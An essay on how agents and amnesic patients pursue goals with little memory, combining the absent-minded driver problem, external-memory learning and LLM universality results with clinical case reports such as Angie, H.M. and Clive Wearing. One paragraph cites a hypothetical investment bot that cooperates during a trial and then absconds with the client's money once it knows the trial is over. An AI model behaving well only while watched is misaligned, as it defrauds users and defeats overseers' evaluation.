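*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) presents the best-known puzzle about forgetting. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

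Any definite plan treats both exits alike, so he cannot be sure of getting home. If he plans to exit he gets 0, and if he plans to drive on he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, takes the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so he expects

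4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, his expected payoff is 1.25. The highest expected payoff is 4/3, which he gets by driving on with probability *p* = 2/3, where the slope of the payoff curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero. On average, he then ends up in the disastrous area on three trips out of nine, at home on two and at the motel on four.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver is not allowed to use any external device to keep track of where he is. If he were, he could stick a note on the dashboard at the first exit. His rule would be to put up a note and drive on if he sees none, and to exit if he sees one. He would get home every time and earn 4. The note carries only one bit, but it raises his expected payoff by 4 − 4/3 = 8/3, and he still doesn't need to remember the road behind him.

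Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the effect of forgetting by dividing the best payoff with full recall by the best payoff without it. For the driver, this ratio is 3. They prove that a lone player who plays optimally loses nothing by forgetting if chance plays no part and no situation can recur without the player recognizing it. Such a player can work out every move in advance, and so doesn't need to remember making them.

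When situations do recur, the disadvantage of having no memory has no upper limit. Berker and colleagues imagine Lenny, who must choose left for the first half of an even number of rounds and right for the second half. His memory is reset after each round, and if he makes one mistake, he gets nothing. He can do no better than toss a coin in every round, which succeeds once in 16 attempts with four rounds and about once in a million with twenty. He could win every time if a counter on the wall showed him which round he was in.

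The driver has a second problem, which interested Piccione and Rubinstein most. Suppose he may not randomize and decides in the bar to drive on at every exit. When he reaches one, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now would give him an average payoff of 2 instead of 1. He wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things. Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. If he follows the best plan, driving on with probability *p* = 2/3, he should believe at an exit that it is the first with probability 3/5, and a new plan with *p* = 1/3 then looks better. The only plan he would not want to revise at an exit has *p* = 4/9, and its average payoff is just 32/27, or about 1.19.

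Piccione and Rubinstein call sticking to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they have no firm view of how to resolve the paradox. One resolution is for the driver to treat his behavior at the other exit as fixed when he reconsiders. Exiting and continuing then have the same expected payoff, 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the original plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), denies that there is a paradox, because planning and acting involve different considerations. Whichever view is right, a forgetful agent can lose by recalculating at every decision, and it may do better to follow a rule it adopted when it could see the whole problem.

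Even finding that rule becomes hard when there are more exits. The driver's payoff is a polynomial in *p* because he uses the same *p* each time he reaches an exit. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that planning with imperfect recall is in general equivalent to maximizing polynomials, which is NP-hard. The researchers generated 61 test problems, and a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny ones. Faster methods could handle much larger problems, but they found only strategies that no small adjustment would improve, which may not be the best ones.

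### Agents that write their own notes

The driver's note came from someone who already understood the problem. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) asked whether an agent could learn to use notes by trial and error. They gave a memoryless agent some external bits, each 0 or 1, which it could see along with everything else and change through extra actions. They compare this to writing a grocery list, tying a string around a finger or leaving a book by the door so as not to forget it.

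In one task, a cart has to drive from an unloading place to a loading place and back, but it can't detect whether it is loaded, so halfway along it can't determine which way to go. One bit of external memory solves this. The cart sets the bit to 1 at the unloading place and drives right while it reads 1. At the loading place it sets the bit to 0, and it drives left while it reads 0. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the agent and its bits together is as good as any policy with internal memory.

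Peshkin and colleagues ran two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, on five tasks:

- a small problem from earlier work whose best policy needs no memory, so the agent had no bit
- a maze with 11 states that produce only 6 different observations
- the cart task with three locations
- the cart task with five locations
- the five-location task with a second loading place, where the agent is punished for picking up the wrong load.

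Both algorithms learned the first three tasks easily. On the five-location task, most runs settled on the shortest possible trip of nine steps, though some found it and then lost it. With a second loading place, VAPS consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. When the cart picked up the wrong load, SARSA penalized every step of the trip equally, while VAPS penalized the step that had caused the problem more heavily.

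These agents did keep a table of numbers between trips, which the algorithms adjusted after each one, for up to 1,000 trips in the harder tasks. The bit replaced only the memory of the current trip. The table's nearest counterpart is procedural memory in a patient and the weights in a language model. The experiments therefore support the modest claim that an agent with well-trained habits can get by with very little memory of recent events if it can write something down.

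An agent can also fail to learn to write useful notes. In *The act of remembering* (2020), agents trained with two standard algorithms and given one bit of memory to write to could not consistently solve a task that required tracking whether gravity was on. This was partly because an agent could change the bit regardless of what had happened, and so change what it took its situation to be. Leonard does the same in *Memento* when he orders a tattoo of Teddy's license plate.

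An agent may not need to write anything on purpose. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees another observation came earlier. If Alice always folds the corner of a page when she stops reading, she can tell from a folded corner that she has seen that page unfolded. The paper proves that an agent can drop at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact and still predict the next observation equally well.

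Martin and colleagues also trained simple agents to find a hidden goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 adjustable numbers per action than an agent without a visible path earned with 64. The experimenters drew that path, so it was closer to a signpost than to a memory, but they also report that agents can benefit from trails they leave themselves, without being instructed to use them.

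Any policy with limited memory becomes memoryless if we count its memory as part of the world's state. The mathematics is the same whether we count Otto's notebook as part of his mind or part of the world, so it doesn't settle the question of where his mind ends.

### A small controller and a long tape

To explain how much an agent could do with unlimited notes and almost no memory of its own, Boaz Barak ended his post on *Memento* by pointing to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells and a controller with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in one cell. That symbol and the controller's current state determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. With the right program, such a machine can carry out any computation that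 any computer can, although it reads only one cell at a time.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, built a universal Turing machine out of a language model and an outside memory. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, so its controller carries less than four bits from one step to the next. At each step, a simple program fetched an instruction and the current symbol from the memory and put them into the prompt of Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The program then stored what the model wrote, including which instruction came next, so the model did not have to carry over even those four bits. The model's weights never changed, and Schuurmans could show that the whole system could run any algorithm by checking the model's responses to a small set of prompts.

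By itself, a deterministic model that reads a limited amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, so there are computations it cannot do. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that an unaided model can simulate a universal Turing machine if it can keep writing without limit and use its own output as the tape. This answers the possible objection that the program around Schuurmans's model did some of the computation.

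A Turing machine reads its tape perfectly, but people and language models make mistakes. Barak acknowledges that this makes the problem harder and points to tools for computing reliably despite errors, such as error-correcting codes and interactive proofs. The simplest code is repetition. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an agent that writes three copies and goes with the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Repetition protects against accidental errors, but not against an agent like Leonard, who could write the same lie three times.

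These results rule out the objection that a system keeping nothing between steps could never do the computation a long project requires. But a universal machine computes whatever its program specifies, and being universal doesn't make it want anything.

### Where the goal comes from

In all these models, the researchers set the goal in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein stipulate that home is worth 4 to the driver, and Peshkin and colleagues decide when the cart earns a reward. The theorems are about how well an agent can do by that standard, and they don't show that the agent cares about it. A policy can even be optimal for a goal that nobody would attribute to the agent, such as the goal of staying in place when the agent is a rock.

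The mathematical models also treat goals and memory as separate. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot called Bobble, which offers Alice a free trial before she hands over her money. If Bobble remembers whether the trial is over, its best plan is to behave well during the trial and then run off with the money, so Alice turns it down. If it can't tell, cheating might expose it during the trial, so it cooperates throughout and both end up better off. Bobble's payoffs are the same in both versions. Comparing the versions assumes that an agent can have a goal without remembering, which the argument from memory denies. The mathematics shows that this assumption is coherent, but not that it is true of any patient or AI model.

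New goals are harder to pursue without memory. In another example from Berker and colleagues, a player called Dory sees one of *n* options drawn at random and has to choose that option twice. She chooses correctly the first time because she can still see the draw. By the second choice she has forgotten it and has to guess, so she succeeds at the whole task with probability 1/*n*. A patient who decided on Monday to repaint the kitchen is in the same position on Tuesday, unless she sees the paint cans.

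The mathematical models also leave open whose goal it is. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the forgetful decision-maker is an organization. Its many agents share the same interests, act at different times and follow common instructions because they cannot easily communicate. One employee could be at the first exit and another at the second, and the best value of *p* would still be 2/3. The same equations therefore describe both a single AI model that pursues one aim through a hundred sessions and a hundred short-lived agents that happen to have the same instructions.

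## Case reports of people who ran their lives from notes

In theory, an agent with almost no memory can pursue a distant goal if it can write things down or see its progress from its surroundings. A few people with severe amnesia have lived roughly like this for decades. The most successful is a woman researchers call Angie.

### Angie

In 1985 Angie was a 29-year-old special education teacher working on a PhD. According to Lemonick, she was driving when a flu shot sent her into anaphylactic shock, and she hit a telephone pole. The crash badly damaged her medial temporal lobes and left her with severe anterograde amnesia. She had no access to treatment, and she eventually lost her friends, her fiancé and her job.

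Duff, Wszalek and colleagues (2008), in *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands*, describe Angie at age 50. Her IQ was 126, and her General Memory Index, a summary of several memory tests, was 49. Both scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about 4% of people have an IQ as high as hers, and only about one in 3,000 has a memory score as low. So her memory had not returned to normal in the two decades since the crash.

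In those years she moved to a new town, went back to graduate school, and married a man with three children, whom she helped raise. She made several close friends and did well as a project manager at an educational testing company. Duff and colleagues call her case unique in the literature because she achieved so much with such severe amnesia. They also report that her identity and sense of self continued to mature after the injury.

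Angie was interested in education before the crash, and she presumably wanted a family too, since she was engaged at the time. But she met her husband and his children, and took the job, after her memory had failed. This makes her a better test than a patient who carries on with an old life, because these particular commitments can't date from before the injury.

### How Angie kept track

Neal Cohen, who studied Angie with Duff, told the Beckman Institute (2006) that he saw only two strategies for people with amnesia. They can learn to use external memory aids or get more out of the kinds of memory that still work. He said memory exercises had not proved very helpful. Angie used external aids for most things and practice for a few.

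She had sticky notes all over her house. At work she wrote extensive notes of her thoughts, kept papers in color-coded folders and heavily annotated her calendar. She could have learned from a bare calendar entry that she had a meeting at ten, but not why she had called it, so the annotations probably mattered as much as the entries. The notes of her thoughts saved her from working out the same conclusions again. The color-coding let her find the right papers without remembering where she had put them.

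Angie also built in several layers of redundancy. Losing a note is worse for her than for most people, because she won't remember that there was one. Suppose she overlooks one reminder in ten. With two reminders for the same task that fail independently, she would miss both only one time in a hundred.

Her cleverest method was to have her subordinates report on their projects one at a time in staff meetings, take notes while they talked, and then repeat what they had told her. Her employees thought this was an open style of leadership, in which the boss acknowledged their ideas. Angie came away with an up-to-date written summary of every project from the people who knew it best, and they could correct her if she repeated something wrongly. Her employees remembered much of what a manager normally has to remember, and the meetings let her learn it from them without admitting that she had forgotten.

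Angie relied on habit to drive. Through relentless practice, she learned the route from home to the supermarket and back, and the routes from home to the children's schools. But she couldn't combine these routes to drive from the supermarket to a school. If she came to a detour on a familiar route, she had to drive back home.

This is how a memoryless policy behaves. Angie knew which way to turn at each familiar corner without keeping track of the trip. If she came to an unfamiliar one, she had no practiced response and could not work out a new route the way a driver with a mental map of the town could. Going home was a sensible fallback, since all her routes started there. Habit covered only the driving, so something else had to prompt her to set out, presumably the notes and the calendar.

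When people asked Angie what she did for a living, she answered, "I manage projects." She could not say what kind of projects they were, what the job involved, what her colleagues' names were or how much she earned.

Angie couldn't name her project from memory, but when she sat at her desk with the folder open, she could see which project it was and what she had to do. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens his notebook. On their view, Angie could have the goal of finishing the project while the folder was still in the drawer. Someone who rejects that view can say that she took up the goal again each time she read her notes, but either way she did the job successfully.

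She told the researchers that she had to watch out for a certain coworker at the office, who would "stab you in the back", but she couldn't say how she had come to feel that way. Perhaps she had read a warning in her own notes, or perhaps a few bad encounters left her with a feeling that outlasted her memory of them, as the pinprick did with Claparède's patient. Either way, she could still act on the lesson without remembering how she had learned it.

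Angie relied mostly on her notes and on what her staff told her to pursue her aims at work, and partly on habit to run errands. Her intelligence and her determination to seem normal explain why she built such an elaborate system and stuck to it. But wanting something was not enough by itself, since she lost her job and her fiancé after the crash even though she presumably wanted to keep both.

### Relying on family and friends

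*Long-Term Neuropsychological, Neuroanatomical, and Life Outcome in Hippocampal Amnesia* (Warren, Duff and colleagues, 2012) describes another woman who did unusually well, patient 1846. At 30 she had a prolonged epileptic seizure, during which her brain was short of oxygen. Researchers tested her repeatedly over the next 18 years and found her memory impairment remained severe and stable. Even so, at 48 she was living "a full and mostly independent adult life", with the help of a large network of family and friends.

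*Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* gives Patient 1846's IQ as 84, which is 42 points below Angie's, and her General Memory Index as 57. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* puts her hippocampal volume more than four standard deviations below that of a matched comparison group. A person evidently doesn't need a high IQ to live well with a memory this poor, provided that other people can do some of the remembering.

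But if other people do the remembering, it's harder to tell whose goals these are. Suppose 1846 suggests a lunch, and her friend phones on the day to remind her. The lunch is still her project, because the friend only does what a calendar would. If her relatives decide what needs doing each day and ask her to do it, the project is theirs, however willingly she carries it out. The description "mostly independent" suggests that many of her goals are her own, but her typical week probably includes both kinds of project. The same uncertainty arises with a language model if a user types in the next step of a project every morning.

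Patients may also contribute more to such partnerships than expected. Cohen's laboratory had amnesic patients and their caregivers repeatedly describe objects to each other. The pairs arrived at shorter, more efficient descriptions, and Cohen told the Beckman Institute that they did "extraordinarily well". So a husband who has worked with his amnesic wife for years may be able to prompt her with far fewer words than a stranger would need.

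This kind of help can be very hard on the helpers. In The Independent's *Amnesia the reality*, Luke Griggs of the brain injury charity Headway says that partners can turn into carers and lose their intimacy with the patient. Unlike a notebook, a husband can also get tired or leave, as Angie's first fiancé did.

### Lonni Sue Johnson's schedule

Lonni Sue Johnson consulted her written schedule several times an hour, but she could not live alone. Before her illness she was an illustrator, played the viola in orchestras and chamber groups, and flew her own small planes from her airstrip. In December 2007, at 57, she developed herpes simplex encephalitis. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* reports that the disease destroyed about 96% of her left hippocampus and all of her right one. Lemonick writes that her amnesia was more severe than Angie's.

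After the illness, Johnson took up making puzzles. She treated this as her job and worked at it with great concentration and enjoyment. She came to need a schedule because she wanted to know when meals and doctor's visits were likely to interrupt her. Her sister Aline said that with the schedule, "she's not floating around in time anymore." Johnson carried it everywhere, checked off what she had done and added new items as she learned of them. When someone asked what she was doing the next day, she replied that she had to check her schedule.

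Yet Johnson did not admit to having a memory problem, and she told Lemonick more than once that she thought her memory was pretty good. She used her written schedule constantly without the insight into her condition that had helped Angie so much. She probably used it because it told her what she wanted to know at the time, such as when lunch was, and let her get on with her puzzles.

Johnson may have needed notes less for the puzzles, since she could see from a half-finished puzzle on the table what was left to do. She had also been drawing for most of her life, so her inclination to make things was probably an old one. Other people arranged much else for her. For one study, she agreed aloud to take part, but her legal guardian gave the written consent.

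She had the most trouble making choices. Lemonick describes her wavering between going to dinner and attending to her dying mother. She could see on a schedule that dinner was at six, but she would still have to judge whether dinner mattered that day. According to Lemonick, she could devise strategies only for the simplest problems. His explanation is that people solve harder problems by imagining possible outcomes based on memories of similar situations.

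Her inability to form new memories accounts for only part of this. The infection damaged areas well beyond the hippocampus, and she also lost a great deal of old knowledge. Medical Xpress' *How a woman with amnesia defies conventional wisdom about memory* (2016) reports that she no longer recognized a Van Gogh and could not recall a single famous composer. She had kept knowledge connected with her skills, and could explain how to prepare a watercolor palette and how to keep a plane from stalling. Notes are most useful to a reader who already knows a lot, because a short entry such as "renew passport" leaves out nearly everything one has to know to do it.

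### J.C. and a system that improved

J.C. was 20 when an aneurysm burst in his brain. When he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly could not remember anything from one minute to the next. Ten years later he was compensating for many of his problems with a sophisticated system of external aids.

*Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) describes how J.C., a patient with amnesia, developed his system of memory aids. J.C. helped to write the report, which is based on notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept over ten years.

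J.C. constantly refined his system, which is harder to explain than his use of one. To improve a method, a person has to notice that it failed and do something differently next time, and J.C. would soon forget the failure. But he could get around this by changing the system at once. For example, if he missed a train because he had written down the departure time but hadn't set an alarm, he could immediately write "set an alarm for every train" at the front of his diary. He could then follow the rule a month later without knowing what led to it.

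Herd's imaginary office worker, who never learns that two fields tend to get reversed, could use the same trick. He would need to recognize that an error is worth recording and then write it where he is sure to look. J.C. also had help from an aunt and a psychologist, who could remember last month and may have spotted patterns he missed. To live with amnesia, he therefore relied on the written system and on people who could help him repair it. The wish to get by must have been his own, since someone who didn't care would hardly have kept at it for ten years.

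### A patient who may not be able to form habits

*Profound anterograde amnesia following routine anaesthetic and dental procedure* (Burgess and Chadalavada, 2015) describes a man, WO, who may not be able to learn driving routes by practice, as Angie did, or get into the habit of checking a schedule, as Johnson did. In 2005, when he was 38, he had something like a prolonged faint during an anesthetic injection and root canal. He has had anterograde amnesia ever since, although Burgess and Chadalavada found no structural change in his brain and no psychological explanation.

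WO, whom the press calls William, forgets more slowly than most patients with hippocampal damage. He keeps new memories for 90 minutes, according to Dental Products Report's *Man's (un)forgettable dental visit results in bizarre amnesia*, and he remembers his identity and his life up to the start of the dental procedure. Burgess and Chadalavada compare him with four similar patients reported earlier. All five can learn, but they forget completely within hours or days. They also lose implicit learning, which affects behavior without conscious recollection and which other amnesic patients usually keep.

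If the same is true outside the clinic, William can't count on forming a habit of looking at his notes, so someone or something has to show them to him every time. There is little evidence about how he manages. Listverse, a popular website rather than a clinical source, reports that he wakes up every morning believing it is still 2005, and that his wife has written notes of major events for him. If so, he would depend on his wife and her notes for the facts he needs to continue anything he has started since 2005, while his values and older aims would come from the life he still remembers.

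Of all these patients, William looks most like a language model with a file of notes. His old knowledge stops at a fixed date, and he can work normally for ninety minutes before he starts again from the same point. That is long enough to cook a meal or write a letter, so he should have little trouble pursuing a goal in that time. But the published accounts are mostly about what he forgets and don't describe him finishing a long project, so he is much weaker evidence than Angie that people with amnesia can pursue long-term goals.

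### Why so few people manage it

These people are exceptions. Allen writes that people with amnesia usually need help in daily life. In *Memory as Social Glue*, Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) found Angie's marriage and new friendships surprising, because they did not match their own patients or most earlier reports. They gave a questionnaire about close relationships to H.C., a woman who has had amnesia since shortly after birth, and to relatives of two other patients. One of those two, D.A., had a professional career before encephalitis left him amnesic in 1993. He had made one new close friend in the two decades since.

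Test scores do not explain who does well:

| Patient | IQ | General memory score | Life after the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angie | 126 | 49 | Married, helped to raise three stepchildren, managed projects |
| H.C. | 106 | 49 | Finished high school and a year of college, engaged at 23 |
| 1846 | 84 | 57 | Mostly independent, with help from family and friends |
| D.A. | 117 | 74 | Had to leave his career, sees mainly family and friends |

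Researchers used different editions of the memory test, so small differences in scores mean little. But D.A. scored 25 points higher than Angie on memory, and his IQ is also well above average. He still could not keep working, which suggests that intelligence and some remaining memory are not enough to do so.

Davidson and colleagues suggest several other influences, including personality, opportunities to meet people and the motivation to recover or to appear unimpaired. Angie was strongly motivated in this way, as were Jay and Alex, two of Barbara Wilson's patients. But Davidson and colleagues think D.A. resembles Angie in this respect, so motivation can't be the whole explanation either. D.A.'s illness also damaged part of his frontal lobes, although he did well on tests of planning and control.

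Wilson (1996), in *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, used a long-term follow-up study to show that patients' age, the severity of their memory loss and any additional cognitive problems help to predict how they get on. J.C., Angie and 1846 were 20, 29 and 30 when they became amnesic, while D.A. was about 40 and Johnson was 57. Johnson also had the most extensive additional losses. These cases fit Wilson's findings but can't confirm them, because there are only five and researchers singled them out for other reasons.

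Even people who have had their whole lives to adapt can find work hard. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes Jon, who lost about half the volume of both hippocampi to a lack of oxygen around birth. He attended normal school until he was 18 and has an average verbal IQ. His memory makes work difficult for him, though he has found a job as a gardener's assistant.

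### How far to trust the success stories

Doctors tend to write up the patients who surprise them. Burgess says in Dental Tribune's *Man loses memory after root canal treatment* that the team reported William's case partly because they had never seen anything like it. Warren and colleagues call patient 1846's outcome "rare and unlikely". Many other patients may have tried notebooks and given up without anyone publishing a paper about them. We therefore can't tell from these reports how often notes are enough, and it would be wrong to infer from Angie's case that a typical person with a memory like hers could hold a job.

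On the other hand, averages can hide the people who do run their lives from notes. If a patient like Angie is studied with nine others who need daily help, the group as a whole will look incapable of running a household. Pishdadian (2024) defends case studies for a similar reason and recommends combining detailed data on individuals with large, well-matched control samples.

A more serious difficulty is that Angie had some memory left. She knew that she managed projects and that she had a memory problem, both of which she must have learned after the crash. She may also have remembered roughly what she was trying to achieve, and needed her notes only for the details. Someone who thinks goals need memory could reasonably point to this. But knowing that she managed projects wasn't enough to finish any particular one. For that she had to know what was due and who was doing it, and she couldn't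 recall even her colleagues' names.

Angie's efforts to seem fine also make it hard to judge how well she coped. In *Effects of hippocampal amnesia on discourse following traumatic brain injury*, Duff and Kurczek (2011), who call her AK, were particularly struck by how well she concealed her impairment, even in conversation. Her employees may have quietly covered for mistakes without knowing the cause, and so done more of the managing than she or they realized. She could not hide her impairment on a memory test, so her amnesia is less in doubt than how easily she coped.

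Nobody tested what would happen if the notes were taken away. The closest thing to a test is the period just after the crash, when Angie had the same injury and presumably much the same values but had not yet built her system. Her life fell apart, which suggests the system made the difference. But she was also newly injured then and had neither a husband to help her nor years of practice, any of which could also explain why she did worse.

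A proper experiment would remove one support at a time. Researchers could take away Angie's calendar for a week and leave the folders, then return the calendar and cancel the staff meetings. If she missed deadlines but still got the children to school, the researchers would know which goals depended on the calendar and which on habit. But she could lose her job, which is a good reason not to run the experiment. Even with all her aids, Angie found it exhausting to keep up appearances. She took early retirement and stopped taking part in research.

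## Case reports of people who relied on habit and character

No one tested which of Angie's aims would survive without her notes. But several other patients lived for years with few or no notes, and one filled a diary but refused to believe his own entries. These patients had to rely on habits, old values, their immediate surroundings and the people who looked after them.

### H.M.

Henry Molaison, known as H.M., had frequent epileptic seizures that drugs did not control. In 1953, when he was 27, he had an experimental operation in which the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus and most of the amygdala, which helps to process emotion. The seizures became much rarer, but Scoville and Milner (1957) reported that H.M. no longer recognized the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom. His amnesia lasted until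 he died in 2008, aged 82.

H.M. kept his intelligence and could still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is awkward because the mirror reverses the image. Over three days he got faster and made fewer errors, although he remembered nothing of the sessions. He also learned the layout of a house his family moved into five years after his operation. He drew an accurate floor plan of it in 1966 and another in 1977, three years after he had moved out. He had walked through those rooms thousands of times, so he could have found the kitchen without a note.

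H.M. might not have noticed when he was hungry. When researchers asked him to rate his hunger and thirst before and after a meal, his ratings did not change, perhaps because of the damage to his amygdala. Most people eat lunch without a reminder because they get hungry. H.M. seems to have lost some of these internal prompts along with his memory, so amnesia may not explain everything he failed to do for himself.

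He was a courteous man with definite likes and principles. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, recalled that he used to cup her elbow to guide her along the sidewalk. He enjoyed crossword puzzles and thought they helped him remember words. He told her that he had once wanted to be a neurosurgeon, but that blood might have spurted onto his glasses and made him injure the patient.

H.M. also wanted to be useful. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* (MacKay, Johnson and Hadley, 2013) reprints part of a 1970 interview with him, when he was 44. He wondered aloud how his answers would come across on the tape, and when the interviewer assured him they were very helpful, he said he hoped so. Asked what they had been talking about, he named several topics, including Indochina, which had come up more than 100 seconds earlier. Researchers usually assume that he forgot new events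 after about 18 seconds of distraction. MacKay and colleagues suspect that the surgery spared his memory for topics of conversation. If so, he could keep track of the point of a discussion for longer than researchers usually assume.

H.M. had much less to say about the next day. Asked in 1992 what he would do tomorrow, he replied "whatever is beneficial". *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) repeats this anecdote from Corkin, who also reported that H.M. answered other questions about his future with something from the distant past, or not at all. Nobody published a formal study of how well he could imagine events.

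H.M.'s answer may have been a polite way to cover for having no idea, as people with amnesia often have to do, but it is also a fair description of a memoryless policy. He had no plan for the next day, but he did have a standard for judging whatever happened. He relied on other people to supply the options. He lived with his parents, and later a relative who was a psychiatric nurse took him and his mother into her home.

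The donation of H.M.'s brain is the best example of this division of labor. He and his court-appointed conservator both signed a form donating it to science, and researchers examined it after he died. The wish to help other people was his own, and he expressed it repeatedly in conversation. But he could not have kept track of the arrangement for years, so it depended on a signed document and on scientists who knew where it was.

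### Why H.M. did not use notes

Some amnesic patients keep diaries of appointments and plans, but MacKay and colleagues found no evidence that H.M. made or used such reminders. They suggest that he found notes hard to write and to understand later. Writing a useful note requires putting words together in a new way, and they think his surgery damaged this ability too.

Their evidence comes from a test in which H.M. and eight people with normal memory had to describe pictures, using two or three given words in a single sentence. H.M. made more uncorrected errors than the others, such as referring to a man as "her". He seems to have worked around the problem with material he already knew. He strung together familiar word associations, which none of the others did, and relied heavily on stock phrases. He used some version of "I thought of" 93 times when describing 32 ambiguous sentences. He would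 also say a word and then repeat it with an addition, so that "crowded" became "too crowded", apparently to build up a phrase step by step. These methods helped him complete sentences, but they could not help him finish a task the next day.

Other researchers found H.M.'s vocabulary and grammar normal for his age and education, so it is disputed whether he had trouble with language. If he did, the trouble was probably specific to him, since Angie and J.C. both wrote notes that worked for them. H.M. also had less reason to write things down, because other people kept track of his appointments. Researchers found no evidence that he used reminders, but they mostly saw him on visits to the laboratory, so he may have used some that they didn't see.

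H.M.'s case therefore shows little about how much notes could have helped him, but more about what remains without them. He still had likes, manners and moral standards, and he applied them to whatever was going on.

### K.C.

Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., was about 30 when he had a motorcycle accident in 1981. It destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and damaged several other parts of his brain. Afterward he could not recall anything he had done, before the accident or since, although he still knew many facts about the world and himself.

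His personality changed too. As a young man he was carefree and boisterous, and Rosenbaum and Moscovitch report that family and friends called him the "ringleader in mischief". Davidson and colleagues, who knew him later, describe him as polite, cooperative and friendly, but tranquil and reserved. He got on well with people who talked to him, and he could tell what they were thinking and feeling, but he rarely started a conversation himself.

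Every week he swam and played pool through a local program for people with brain injuries, and at one time he volunteered at a library. An old friend visited once a year. In the questionnaire study by Davidson and colleagues, his mother listed five people he was close to, which is within the normal range, but four of them were immediate family. Over three decades he had made no new close friends, while men in the comparison group had made about five on average.

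Pool suits someone with K.C.'s memory impairment because the balls left on the table show how far the game has progressed. K.C. could therefore keep trying to win until the game ended. But somebody else ran the program, and it is unclear whether K.C. would ever have proposed a game himself.

K.C.'s injuries extended well beyond the areas that store new memories, which probably explains much of his passivity. His memory loss may have contributed, since according to Mullally and Maguire he seemed unable to imagine his own future, and this would give him less reason to suggest plans. But other patients with severe amnesia were not passive. D.A., who took part in the same study as K.C., remained gregarious and fond of jokes, H.C. was talkative, and Angie found a husband and a career. K.C. still cared what happened to him, since he made orderly choices when researchers offered him sums of money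 now or later.

The change in K.C.'s character also complicates the idea that character can stand in for memory. He lost his old character in the accident, and presumably lost any aims that depended on a taste for thrills. But his new character was steady, and for three decades visitors met the same courteous man. Someone in his position can keep pursuing the same things only if his character stays the same after the injury, though it can differ from the one he grew up with.

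### Clive Wearing's diary

The English conductor and musicologist Clive Wearing fell ill with herpes simplex encephalitis in 1985, when he was 46. The illness left him with one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record. He forgot new experiences in well under a minute and constantly felt that he had only just become conscious.

Wearing kept a diary in which he would write down the time and note that he was now truly awake for the first time. A few minutes later he would read the entry, conclude that it couldn't be true, cross it out, and write that *now* he was awake for the first time. He did this for page after page. When people pointed out that the earlier entries were in his handwriting, he agreed but insisted that he had not been conscious when he wrote them.

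He had a pen, a notebook, and the habit of both writing in it and reading it, but he didn't trust what he read there. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind only if he automatically endorses what he finds in it, and this man's case shows why that condition matters.

The absentminded driver shows how much depends on this. Suppose he leaves a note on the dashboard at the first exit, and at the second he believes it with probability *t*. If he believes it, he turns off and gets home, which is worth 4. If he doesn't, he takes the second exit for the first, drives on and ends up at the motel, which is worth 1. On average he gets

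4*t* + (1 − *t*) = 1 + 3*t*.

He gets 4 if he always believes the note and 1 if he never does. Without notes, he could average 4/3 by leaving each turn to chance, so the note helps him only if he believes it more than one time in nine. Wearing seems to have almost never believed his diary.

Wearing's diary shows that writing things down is not enough, but he had an unusual reason for doubting what he had written. The entries described how he had felt when he wrote them, which contradicted how he felt when he read them. He might have accepted an entry such as "lunch at one", which would not have clashed with his experience in the same way. Lonni Sue Johnson, who had the same kind of encephalitis, relied happily on her schedule of meals and doctor's visits.

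Other purposes survived without written reminders. Wearing greeted his wife, Deborah, with delight whenever she came into the room, even if she had been gone for only a few minutes. He could still play the piano and conduct a choir. The score showed him what came next and his training let him perform it without remembering the previous page, so he could finish pieces that lasted much longer than his memory did. But he had trained as a musician and married Deborah before his illness.

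### Cases that depend on Oliver Sacks

Many people know of Wearing through the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who wrote about him in *The New Yorker* in 2007. In December 2025, Rachel Aviv reported in the same magazine that Sacks had admitted in his private papers that he invented details in some of his case histories and gave patients words and abilities they did not have. Anything that only Sacks reported now needs independent support.

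Clive Wearing's case has that support. Deborah Wearing described his diary in her memoir *Forever Today* (2005), Barbara Wilson and other clinicians studied him, and filmmakers recorded him in the 1980s. The evidence about H.M. and K.C. comes from research teams that did not include Sacks and that published their test results over decades.

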